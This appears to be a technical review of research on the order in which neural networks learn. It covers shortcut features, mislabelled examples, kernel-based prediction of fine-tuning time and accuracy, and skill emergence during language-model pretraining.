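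Adam has been less disruptive than Muon, and the predicted order held under it for both the eigenfunction tasks and the sine waves. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, whereas Muon equalises whole patterns of weights, which the linear theory uses to rank features.

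## Easy, mislabelled and misleading examples in image classification

The experiments so far ranked whole tasks or the components of a target function, but a network also learns some examples within a single task before others. It classifies typical photographs of ships correctly long before unusual ones, and it fits photographs with wrong labels last. George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared this order in ordinary and nearly linear training. Networks learned easy examples first in both, but hard examples lagged further behind in ordinary training, where the network learns features.

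### Comparing examples at equal loss

George and colleagues switched a network between ordinary and nearly linear training by multiplying the change in its output since the start of training by a factor $\alpha$, a method from Chizat and colleagues. They also divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. Training is ordinary at $\alpha=1$ and nearly linear at $\alpha=100$. As a check, they measured how similar the tangent kernel and the last hidden layer's outputs remained to their initial values, and what share of ReLU neurons kept their initial state (active or inactive). All three measures stayed close to 1 at $\alpha=100$ and fell steadily at $\alpha=1$.

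Nearly linear training is much slower. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 ran for 200 epochs with $\alpha=1$ and for 1,000 in the nearly linear regime, with $\alpha=100$. George and colleagues therefore compared the two networks at points where their average training loss was equal. If one network then has lower loss on some examples, it must have higher loss on others, so the comparison shows how each network's progress is distributed across examples.

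The first comparison of feature learning with nearly linear training used points in a yin-yang pattern, which has large areas of each class and two small discs. When both had the same loss, feature learning did better in the large areas, and nearly linear training did better in and around the discs.

The difficulty of a photograph can be measured with its consistency score, or C-score, which is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on random subsets of the data that leave it out. A photograph that resembles many others of its class scores high. CIFAR-10 was split into ten equal groups by C-score, and the loss on each group was tracked during training. Both networks learned the high-scoring groups first, and the gaps between the groups' losses were larger with feature learning.

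The scores come from networks trained in the usual way, which could make the order look sharper in the ordinary network. In the next test, George and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the hard examples at random, giving 15% of the training photographs a random wrong label. At first both networks learned only the correct labels, and their loss on the wrong ones rose. The nearly linear network began to memorise wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled photographs had fallen to 1.5, and the ordinary network when its loss had fallen to 1.25. (Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3.) The ordinary network also reached a lower test loss.

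Both results held for a VGG-11 network and for other random starts. Ordinary networks followed nearly the same path in the wrong-label test even when the learning rate varied by a factor of 10,000, so a smaller learning rate does not reproduce the effect of $\alpha$.

### Why feature learning widens the separation

These results seem to conflict with Karkada and colleagues' finding that feature learning brings the training times of easy and hard polynomials closer together. A model that George and colleagues solved exactly shows how both can be true.

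The model computes a linear function of the input, but its coefficient along each principal direction of the training inputs is $\theta=w^2/2$, where $w$ is the weight that training adjusts. Let $\mu$ be the sum of the squared inputs along a direction, $\theta_0$ the starting coefficient and $\theta^*$ the coefficient that fits the labels best. Gradient descent on half the summed squared error gives

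$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=2\mu\,\theta\,(\theta^*-\theta)\ \text{ (feature learning)},\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=2\mu\,\theta_0\,(\theta^*-\theta)\ \text{ (linearised)}.$$

A coefficient's growth speeds up its own learning in the first equation but not in the second. The first equation has the same form as the one for a two-layer linear network. With a single output, that network has only one component, whereas this model has a separate component for every direction, so its components can be linked to groups of examples. George and colleagues constructed a dataset in which $\mu\theta^*$ is smallest where $\mu$ is largest, so that the two regimes learn the individual examples in exactly opposite orders.

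To imitate wrong labels, they gave every input a shared coordinate of +1 or −1, which matches the label on correctly labelled examples and has the opposite sign on mislabelled ones. Each input also has its own coordinate, which is zero for all other inputs, so a model can use it to memorise that input's label.

Suppose there are 20 examples, 3 of them mislabelled, and the private coordinates have size 2. The strongest pattern follows the shared coordinate and has $\mu=24$. Fitting it completely gives each example an output of 0.7 or −0.7. The squared error on a correctly labelled example falls from 1 to 0.09, while on a mislabelled one it rises from 1 to 2.89, much like the early rise in the experiment. The remainder of the labels depends on the private coordinates and has $\mu=4$. If we treat this remainder as a single pattern and start every coefficient at 0.001, the equations give:

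| | Linearised | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the remainder when the shared pattern reaches 90% | 32% | 2% |
| Time for the remainder to reach 90%, relative to the shared pattern | 6 | 2.7 |

Feature learning shortens the delay before a network learns the harder pattern, as Karkada and colleagues found, but it also reduces the overlap between learning that pattern and learning the easier one. The linearised model starts learning every pattern immediately. The feature-learning model barely learns a weak pattern for a long time, then learns it quickly. When the linearised model has learned 90% of the shared pattern, its squared error on mislabelled examples is about 1.2. When the feature-learning model reaches the error that the linearised model has on correctly labelled examples at that point, its squared error on mislabelled ones is about 2.4.

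Unlike a real network, the solvable model fixes its directions in advance. George and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer networks on the same artificial data and got similar curves.

### Misleading features

Learning hard examples later helps when their labels are wrong, but it can do harm when they are examples on which a shortcut fails. A shortcut is a feature that is easy to learn and correlates with the label in the training data, but not reliably elsewhere.

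George and colleagues tested two well-known cases. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair. Gender is a shortcut because 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men are. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and most birds appear against the matching background. They trained ResNet18 networks with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, 1 and 100, starting from a pretrained network for Waterbirds only. The test sets had equal numbers of each combination of hair colour and gender, or of bird type and background.

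Early in training, the nearly linear networks did better on these balanced tests. When the networks had equal accuracy on photographs that fit the shortcut, the nearly linear ones were more accurate on the exceptions. But by the end of training, all the networks had similar accuracy, with the feature-learning ones slightly ahead on Waterbirds.

The tangent kernel can show why networks learn shortcuts first. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured how well shortcut labels and true labels aligned with the kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18, after dividing by the kernel's overall size. The shortcut labels aligned better on both Waterbirds and CelebA. In another test, a small patch in the corner of handwritten digit images indicated the class, and larger patches aligned better with the kernel.

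Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels for the photographs based on a trained network's predictions, so their result explains a known failure but does not show that alignment could have predicted it. They also report that alignment may miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true labels.

### When the easier feature crowds out the harder one

A ranking of features shows which one a network learns first, but not whether it ever learns the others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using images that each had a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck.

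Researchers trained four large convolutional networks on images that were half digit and half photograph. They then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, and scored how well the networks' outputs separated the classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Replacing the photographs left the score at 1.00, but replacing the digits lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.54, including in repeats with other pairs of classes. The networks had relied almost entirely on the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

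The digits in this test were both easier to learn and slightly more reliable, so Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which the easier feature was less reliable. A single threshold on one input could predict the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other inputs could predict it perfectly, but only with six thresholds, because the classes alternated in seven bands. Fully connected networks reached about 95% accuracy, and shuffling the simple input reduced their accuracy to chance. When trained without the simple input, the same networks learned the banded inputs and reached 100%.

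This fits the rule that networks use class means first and covariances next, because the two classes have the same mean and variance on each banded input. The optimiser made no difference in related tests, but *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam relied less on a simple misleading feature than those trained with SGD.

A feature learned early can hinder the learning of a later one by removing most of the error that would have driven it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this can happen in a two-layer ReLU network. The label depends on the product of two ±1 inputs, while a third input agrees with the label on most examples. The network learns the third input first, and its output on most examples becomes correct and large. Under the logistic loss, an example whose output is 5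 in the correct direction contributes about 1/75 of its initial gradient, which leaves little to drive learning of the product.

If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up right on nearly every example that fits the shortcut and wrong on nearly every exception. This happens even when there is enough data that the network would have learned the product had the shortcut been absent. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the product but also keeps the shortcut, in separate neurons. In a staircase function, by contrast, the easy term helps the network learn the harder one because the two terms share inputs.

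### How easy a feature is and how reliable it is

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, 2023) separated two properties of features that most datasets confound. Predictivity is how often a feature's sign matches the class, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature. They controlled availability mainly by amplifying the feature in the input.

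Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples containing two hidden features, each along its own random direction in 100 dimensions. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's amplification was 64 times as large. They measured how much more closely a network's decisions followed the shortcut than the core feature, then subtracted the same quantity for the best possible classifier to get a bias between −1 and 1. A fully connected ReLU network had a bias of 0.53, so it relied on the shortcut far more than the data justified. The bias was larger in deeper networks and smaller in networks with linear neurons.

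They then analysed the tangent kernels of two-layer networks. A linear network showed no preference for the more available feature. A ReLU network favoured the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ is the distance of each class mean from zero, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 90% for the core feature and 85% for the shortcut correspond to $\mu=1.28$ and $1.04$. By this rule, the network favours the shortcut when the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's.

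The rule predicts which feature the network favours but is little guide to how strongly. Hermann and colleagues measured the preference by rescaling each feature slightly and taking derivatives of the kernel's prediction. The derivatives for the two features first differed at the ninth order. The analysis also assumes very little variation within each class and approximates the ReLU kernel by a quadratic. The approximate kernel's only two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so the preference does not come from a difference in learning speed.

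Lim and colleagues allow for variation within groups of examples and find that even a linear network depends more on common features than on rare ones. Suppose two groups of images make up 95% and 5% of the data, and their means are perpendicular and of length 1. In the best least-squares fit, the size of the weight on each group's direction is

$$\frac{\pi}{v+\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of the data and $v$ is the variance within groups. For $v=0.5$, the weights are 0.66 and 0.09. For $v=0.001$, they are almost equal, at 0.999 and 0.98. This does not contradict the result for linear networks of Hermann and colleagues. Lim and colleagues describe the best linear fit to the training data, whereas Hermann and colleagues ask whether a network favours the available feature more than the data justify.

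Image experiments provide evidence that availability matters. When the colours of a circle and a square both helped predict the label, a ResNet18 favoured the larger shape even if its colour was somewhat less predictive. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than the best classifier would, and Hermann and colleagues reduced this reliance by enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour.

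### How the amount of data changes the choice

The preferred feature can also change as the training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule based on one feature has a total cost of

$$L+N\ell,$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ the number of examples, and $\ell$ the average number of bits needed to specify each label once the rule is known. A simple but unreliable rule has a small $L$ and a large $\ell$. A more complex and accurate rule becomes cheaper when

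$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}}-\ell_{\text{complex}}}.$$

For example, suppose colour predicts a digit's class with 75% accuracy, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while shape predicts it perfectly but takes 2,000 more bits to describe. The switch from colour to shape then comes at about 2,470 examples. If colour were 90% accurate, the switch would come at about 4,260 examples.

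To estimate $L$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing datasets in which only one feature carried information, and added up the extra loss before the networks had fully learned it. By this measure, a simple rule is one that networks learn from few examples. They then used the difficulty of each feature on its own to predict which one a network will use when several are present.

The experiments used the task of telling digits below 5 from the rest. In one set-up, colour agreed with the class 75% of the time, and networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more. In another, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit's shape, and colour helped only if the network could also read a watermark, which meant memorising 100 patterns. Networks trained on an intermediate amount of data relied on shape. Those trained on more relied on the watermark instead,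 which made them less reliable on images with different watermarks.

Across variations of both set-ups, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at the switch had an ordinary correlation of 0.976. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers. They shifted between features gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The method also requires training many networks to estimate the costs, and it treats each feature separately, which is harder in natural images.

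The compression account is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues. In their combined images, the digits predict every label perfectly, so learning about the vehicles would save no bits, however much data there was. In their artificial data, the simple input leaves about 10% of the labels to chance, or 0.1 bits per example. With 40,000 examples, a perfect rule saves about 4,000 bits, which may be fewer than the extra bits needed to learn the bands. Neither paper measured how many extra bits that takes.

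### Making a network use the harder feature

Networks can learn from the photographs in these combined images if training prevents them from using easier features. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a small fully connected network on the images in successive rounds. After each round, Yunis identified the three input directions with the largest singular values in every weight matrix. The next round started from fresh weights that could not use any of the directions identified so far.

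Yunis then swapped the photograph in each test image for one from the other class. The swap caused almost no errors in the first round, but in later rounds the error rate rose above 60%, so the networks had come to depend on the photographs. A simple classifier using the middle layers of five networks told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for early rounds and 69.3% for late ones. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell, since the remaining information was harder to use. Training with the Muon optimiser did not produce the same change.

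The method hardly helped larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet18s on small ImageNet photographs and tested how useful their internal features were for classifying CIFAR-100. Blocking directions gave 30.4% accuracy, against 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starts. The blocked networks probably learned the same features again in a different arrangement of weights. Penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations raised accuracy to 35.7%, but the same penalty did not improve small language models.

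## Predicting training time and accuracy when a pretrained network is fine-tuned

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random weights. In practice, developers often fine-tune a network that has already learned from a large dataset by training it further on a smaller one. Simplified models work much better for fine-tuning. A network linearised around its pretrained weights can predict training time to within about 20%, and on many language tasks the kernel computed at those weights is nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned network.

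### Why pretrained weights are a better place to linearise

The error of a tangent-line approximation grows roughly as the square of the distance the weights move. A pretrained network that already gets much of a new task right needs only a small change in its output, so its weights tend to stay close to where they started and the error tends to stay small. The test for lazy training by Chizat and colleagues is likewise easier to pass when the target is close to the starting output.

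The kernel should also be better, because a trained network's gradients reflect the features it has learned. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how fast the kernel improves. They trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for varying numbers of epochs, then linearised it and trained only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four epochs, instead of at the start, cut the test error to a third or less. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of ordinary training.

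The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs and slowly after that. During the early phase, ordinary training beat the linearised network even at a very low learning rate, but this advantage later disappeared. The experiment makes linearisation look like a better model of fine-tuning than it is, because Fort and colleagues stopped the linearised training where its test error was lowest and kept the task the same throughout, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the task.

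### Simulating the loss curve

Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, predicted how many steps fine-tuning would take. They computed the pretrained network's output on every training image and the gradient of each output, then used the gradients to calculate the tangent kernel. The outputs, kernel, labels and training settings were enough to simulate training.

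For squared error and gradient descent on the whole training set, the loss at step $t$ is

$$L(t)=\sum_k(\delta y\cdot v_k)^2\,e^{-2\eta\lambda_k t},$$

where $\delta y$ is the difference between the labels and the pretrained network's outputs, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $v_k$ and $\lambda_k$ are the kernel's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. This is the speed law applied to whatever the network still gets wrong. The predicted loss falls fastest at the start and then levels off, so the formula can't produce the plateaus and sudden drops of networks that start from very small weights.

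Cross-entropy has no such formula, so Zancato and colleagues simulate the outputs numerically. With five classes and 150 images per class, they track 3,750 outputs instead of millions of weights. For training in random batches, they add a noise term, estimate its size once at the start, and shrink it as the errors shrink. They account for momentum $m$ by replacing the learning rate with $\eta/(1-m)$, which makes it ten times larger for $m=0.9$. They also compress the gradients by random projection, which roughly preserves inner products and needs a hundredth of the storage.

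They tested the method on ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, using small tasks from seven image collections. Training lasted 150 steps, and they defined training time as the first step at which the loss came within a chosen margin of its final value. In 95% of cases, the prediction was within 13% of the true time for gradient descent and within 20% for random batches. For gradient descent, the errors in steps were:

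| Images | 1% margin, low learning rate | 1% margin, high learning rate | 40% margin, low learning rate | 40% margin, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 9 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Surface textures | 6 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Indoor scenes | 8 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Aircraft | 5 | 21 | 9 | 7 |
| Birds | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 14 | 3 | 3 |

The narrow margin is harder to predict because the loss changes slowly near the end of training. In separate runs that varied the training settings, errors were largest for surface textures. Zancato and colleagues suggest that textures differ so much from ImageNet photographs that the network has to change its features more.

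The simulation took 30 to 45 times less computation than the training it replaced. It predicted the outputs well even though the weights of the real and linearised networks could follow quite different paths. Predicting training time well therefore doesn't require the two networks to have similar weights.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite this work as an application that needs only the relative difficulty of tasks, but it predicts the number of training steps, which is a stronger result than predicting their order. However, it doesn't quite test the order of difficulty, because the definition of training time compares each run with its own final loss. If the loss on a hard task barely falls in 150 steps, the network may count as having converged early.

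### Choosing a network for a task

A related calculation can rank networks. Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, asked which of 30 pretrained networks would be most accurate after fine-tuning on a given task. The networks were pretrained on eight image collections, including food, logos and aerial views. One score measured how well the task's labels aligned with each network's tangent kernel, adjusted for the kernel's average and overall size because gradients can be much larger in one network than in another.

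A score that needs less computation replaced the gradients with the activations just before the final layer, which amounts to using the tangent kernel of a network in which only the final layer can learn. This score had the highest rank correlation with fine-tuned accuracy of all the methods compared. Trying the 30 networks in order of this score took fewer than seven attempts on average to find the best one, compared with 15.5 in random order. Fine-tuning every network took about 48 times as much computation as fine-tuning one standard ResNet-101. Scoring them all and fine-tuning the best three took less than six times as much.

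Deshpande and colleagues rank networks for a single task, while a learning order ranks tasks for a single network. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. For example, a score that measured only the general quality of a network's features might rank networks well, but it would give every task the same score, so it couldn't order them.

The same distinction applies to choosing a language model. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) fine-tunes each candidate on smaller and smaller subsets of the data and uses a scaling law, with no kernel, to extrapolate to the full set. This picks a nearly optimal model with a few hundredths of the usual compute or less. *LENSLLM* (2025) adds a term based on the tangent kernel to the same kind of scaling law.

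### Language tasks and the role of prompts

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) directly compared 14 classification tasks on one pretrained network in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights pretrained to fill in missing words, and gave it 16 or 64 training examples per class. They turned each task into filling in a blank. For a film review, they added "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". They fine-tuned the model on the training examples, and separately fitted the same examples with the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights.

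The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. Six of the results with 64 examples per class were:

| Task | Fine-tuned | Kernel | Rank when fine-tuned | Rank with kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR (opinion of a product) | 94.3% | 93.7% | 1 | 1 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% | 2 | 8 |
| SST-2 (opinion of a film) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 4 | 3 |
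| SNLI (whether one sentence implies or contradicts another) | 77.3% | 65.5% | 9 | 12 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 68.9% | 66.5% | 12 | 10 |
| MNLI (like SNLI, with more varied text) | 68.7% | 60.4% | 13 | 13 |

Across all 14 tasks, the kernel's scores and the fine-tuned scores have a rank correlation of 0.87. The pretrained model's score before fine-tuning predicts the fine-tuned score much less well. On the 13 tasks other than AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, its rank correlation with the fine-tuned score is 0.47, compared with 0.88 for the kernel. Some of the agreement is easy to get, since a task with five classes comes last in both rankings.

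High kernel accuracy doesn't prove that fine-tuning itself is nearly linear. Malladi and colleagues tested for linearity by checking whether the tangent-line approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant. Only eight tasks consistently passed, using thresholds the researchers set by hand. On AG News, the kernel was accurate, but the learning rate that worked best for fine-tuning with Adam took the model outside the linear range.

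On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning when the prompt was used (88.3% versus 89.0% accuracy), but fell far behind when a new classifier replaced the prompt (62.3% versus 79.7%). Malladi and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. If the pretrained model would solve the prompted task perfectly in the limit of infinite width, fine-tuning becomes linear in that limit, because the model has almost nothing left to change.

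They attribute the failures to unsuitable prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a blank and a colon, and the SNLI and MNLI prompts put "Maybe" between two sentences, which is often ungrammatical. The kernel also did badly on opinion tasks when the prompt was a blank with no other words, which supports this explanation. But it doesn't fit every case, because before fine-tuning the model was close to chance on RTE, where the kernel worked, and well above chance on SNLI and MNLI, where it didn't.

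### Tests on more recent models

Researchers have since tested the tangent-line approximation on much larger language models. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports errors between about 0.0008 and 0.018 on two tasks for three models with 7 to 13 billion weights. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) estimated how the choice of extra training data would change a model's loss on a target task. Its estimates were within 1% of the true losses for five language models. In one application to an 8-billion-weight Llama model, real fine-tuning took 43 times as much computation as the estimates. These results are for fine-tuning that changes the weights only slightly. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025), for instance, measured the error when the weights had moved by 0.05% to 0.25% of the size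 of the pretrained weights.

None of these tests ranks tasks by difficulty. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, did so, though mainly on RoBERTa-base again. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Beforehand, they computed the kernel on 32 examples from each task and took its condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest after adding a small constant to both. For one choice of layers, the results were:

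| Task | Condition number | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| SST-2 (opinion of a film) | 451 | 83.6% |
| Yelp (opinion of a business) | 39 | 88.2% |
| IMDb (opinion of a film) | 10 | 89.5% |

The order was also perfect for two of the other three choices, while the third swapped Yelp and IMDb. If we rank tasks by test loss instead of accuracy, that third choice gives the perfect order and all the others swap Yelp and IMDb. Computing the kernel for Yelp took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours.

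Four tasks are too few to establish a rule. The condition number also ignores the labels, which is a more basic weakness. Shuffling a task's labels would make generalisation impossible but would not change the condition number. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also found that the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the ratio mostly reflected the largest one. Their bounds on the training loss don't explain why a larger top eigenvalue would make a task harder. The condition number may only reflect differences between the texts in the four datasets.

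### Whether a fixed kernel is enough

A common objection to kernel accounts is that a fixed kernel can't learn new features. In the infinite-width limit that Jacot and colleagues studied, training on one task doesn't change the kernel, so only a different starting output carries over to the next. Real pretraining helps with new tasks far more than this would allow, so it must change the kernel, which means it can't be lazy training.

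The usual reply is that the kernel account only has to cover fine-tuning, since pretraining has already supplied the features and fine-tuning just combines them in new proportions. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) supports this with measurements of the kernel during the fine-tuning of large language models. The kernel changed, but its entries stayed in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplified existing features. As in training from scratch, if the kernel grows by a similar factor for each task, the predicted times change but the order of tasks doesn't.

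This reply covers only tasks for which pretraining has supplied the right features. It also risks becoming circular if the only sign that features were missing is that a kernel failed. Malladi and colleagues propose a check that needs no fine-tuning. It compares two pretrained models that differ only in width to see whether the wider one is closer to the right answers. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for their theorem to apply. They could run only a rough version because RoBERTa-large is both wider and deeper than RoBERTa-base.

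## Skills in language-model pretraining

Before fine-tuning, a language model already has many skills. It gets most of them in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To find the order in which it learns them, researchers test each skill on every checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

### The measured order

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured when public models with 410 million to 13 billion weights learn each of 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple tasks together, such as translating "hola" into English and writing the answer backwards. Each prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case, and only an exact answer counts as correct. A task's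 emergence time is the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy passes a threshold, set at 80% in the main comparison.

The language models first learned to copy text and, in simple cases, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Next they learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to produce word forms such as plurals, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many tasks that combine simpler ones came late or not at all.

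Models acquired skills in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models' emergence times averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, which are the same size, although one trained mostly on natural language and the other on much more code. Being similar in size seems to matter more than belonging to the same family. Pythia-1.4B had a correlation of 0.92 with OLMo-2 1B, which comes from another developer, but only 0.66 with OLMo-2 13B. The two OLMo-2 models had a correlation of 0.72 with each other.

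Some of the paper's counts don't match. It describes nine models, which would make 36 pairs, but reports 45 pairs. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia-2.8B, which accounts for the difference. The appendix uses 36 pairs, but compares up to 107 tasks per pair instead of 91.

Liu and colleagues also expected each composite to emerge no earlier than its components. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one component, and in 3 it came before both. The paper lists only 38 composites, half of 76, and doesn't explain the difference.

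The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because ties and composites that the model never learns both count as successes. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing the letters of the answer, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. If the 76 cases count every composite twice, these twelve could account for 24 of the 54 successes. The other composites would then have followed the expected order in only 30 of 52 cases, or 58%.

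All three cases in which a model learned a composite task before both of its components involved giving the first letter of a word. One possible reason is that related words in two languages often start with the same letter, so a model can sometimes find the first letter of a translation without knowing the translation.

### How the definition of "learned" affects the agreement

The agreement between models depends heavily on how one defines emergence. An absolute threshold is the same accuracy for every model. A relative threshold is a fraction of the best accuracy that the particular model ever reaches on the task. Liu and colleagues compared four definitions on 36 pairs of models:

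| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They attribute the drop to weak models. If a model's accuracy on a task peaks at 10%, it reaches half its peak at 5%, perhaps very early and by luck, even though it never learns the task. This is a good reason to distrust relative thresholds, but absolute thresholds also have a problem.

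Under an absolute threshold, some tasks never emerge. Liu and colleagues give all of these the same emergence time, just after the end of the training period they studied. If two models fail on the same tasks, these ties raise their rank correlation, regardless of the order in which they learn the other tasks. For example, suppose two models fail on the same 30 of 90 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. With the usual treatment of ties, their rank correlation would still average about 0.69. If they failed on the same 45, it would average about 0.86.

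A relative threshold removes most of these shared failures, because a model always reaches half of its own best accuracy at some point. Their removal may therefore explain part of the fall from 0.86 to 0.53. Shared failures could also explain why models of similar size agree best, since small models probably fail on many of the same tasks. A correlation restricted to tasks that both models learned would settle this, but the paper doesn't give one. There is strong evidence that models agree on which tasks are easy and which they can't learn, but weaker evidence that they learn the remaining tasks in the same order.

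The checkpoints are also too far apart to separate many tasks. Liu and colleagues used about 20 per model, taken from up to the first trillion tokens of training. If 20 checkpoints were spread evenly over a trillion tokens, they would be about 50 billion tokens apart, but they report a gap of roughly 20 billion. With 91 tasks and 20 checkpoints, more than four tasks share a checkpoint on average.

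Three of the logic tasks have only 12 questions each, with answers such as true or false. Random guessing gets at least 10 of the 12 right about 2% of the time, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 independent attempts is about 32%. Requiring three successful checkpoints in a row guards against such luck and lowers the mean correlation only to 0.79, so lucky passes can't explain much of the agreement.

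### Predicting learning curves from a model's representations

Liu and colleagues could also predict how accuracy on a composite task had changed during training without using its scores at earlier checkpoints. For each task, they took prompts that the model answered correctly, recorded its internal activations at the position where the answer begins, and averaged them. The result is a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task inside the model. (For one model, they used the outputs of a few attention heads instead.)

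They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each point in training from the other tasks' accuracies at the same point. Tasks whose function vectors were close to that of the left-out task had the most influence on the prediction. The method is kernel ridge regression, with a kernel based on the distance between function vectors, not the tangent kernel.

Across 26 composites, the average $R^2$ was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy. The prediction was nearly perfect for translating from French to English in capitals ($R^2=0.99$), but much worse for translating from English to French in capitals ($R^2=0.51$).

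The $R^2$ here is a squared correlation, so it measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape, not its height. A predicted curve that rises at the right times but levels off at 40% instead of 80% can still score 1. When the prediction for OLMo-2 13B used only the simple tasks, $R^2$ rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, while the average error grew from 10 to 24 points. Most accuracy curves also rise during training, so even a crude guess would correlate with them to some extent. The paper doesn't compare the method with a simple alternative, such as the average curve of all the other tasks.

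The method can't forecast a learning order before training. It needs prompts that the model answers correctly, so the model must already be able to do the missing task at least sometimes. It also needs the other tasks' learning curves from the same run.

### Frequent tokens come first

The training text offers clues, before training begins, about what a model will learn first. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a model with 124 million weights five times, changing the starting weights and the order of the text each time. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and tracked the model's predictions for a million individual tokens in unseen text. Each run covered about 33 billion tokens, so an entire run would fit between two checkpoints 50 billion tokens apart.

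The model learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less often. After about 1,000 steps, or 33 million tokens, its predictions most closely resembled the frequencies of individual tokens. They then came to resemble the statistics of two, three, four and five consecutive tokens, in that order. This fits Rende and colleagues' finding that transformers learn interactions among a few words before interactions among many.

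The curves for a given token were similar across runs. Typically, a curve from one run was closer to the curve for the same token in another run than to 99.93% of the other curves. Many curves rose or fell suddenly at the same point in every run, although the text came in a different order each time. Chang and colleagues conclude that some predictions become learnable only once the model has learned others, much as learning one term of a staircase function makes the next learnable.

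Their results also show how a relative threshold can mislead. They counted a token as learned when the model's surprisal for it had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest value. Some of the most improbable tokens seemed to be learned very early. But in 96% of a group of 122 such cases, the model never improved on random guessing by more than 5%, so it took very little improvement to reach the halfway point.

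### Frequency times strength

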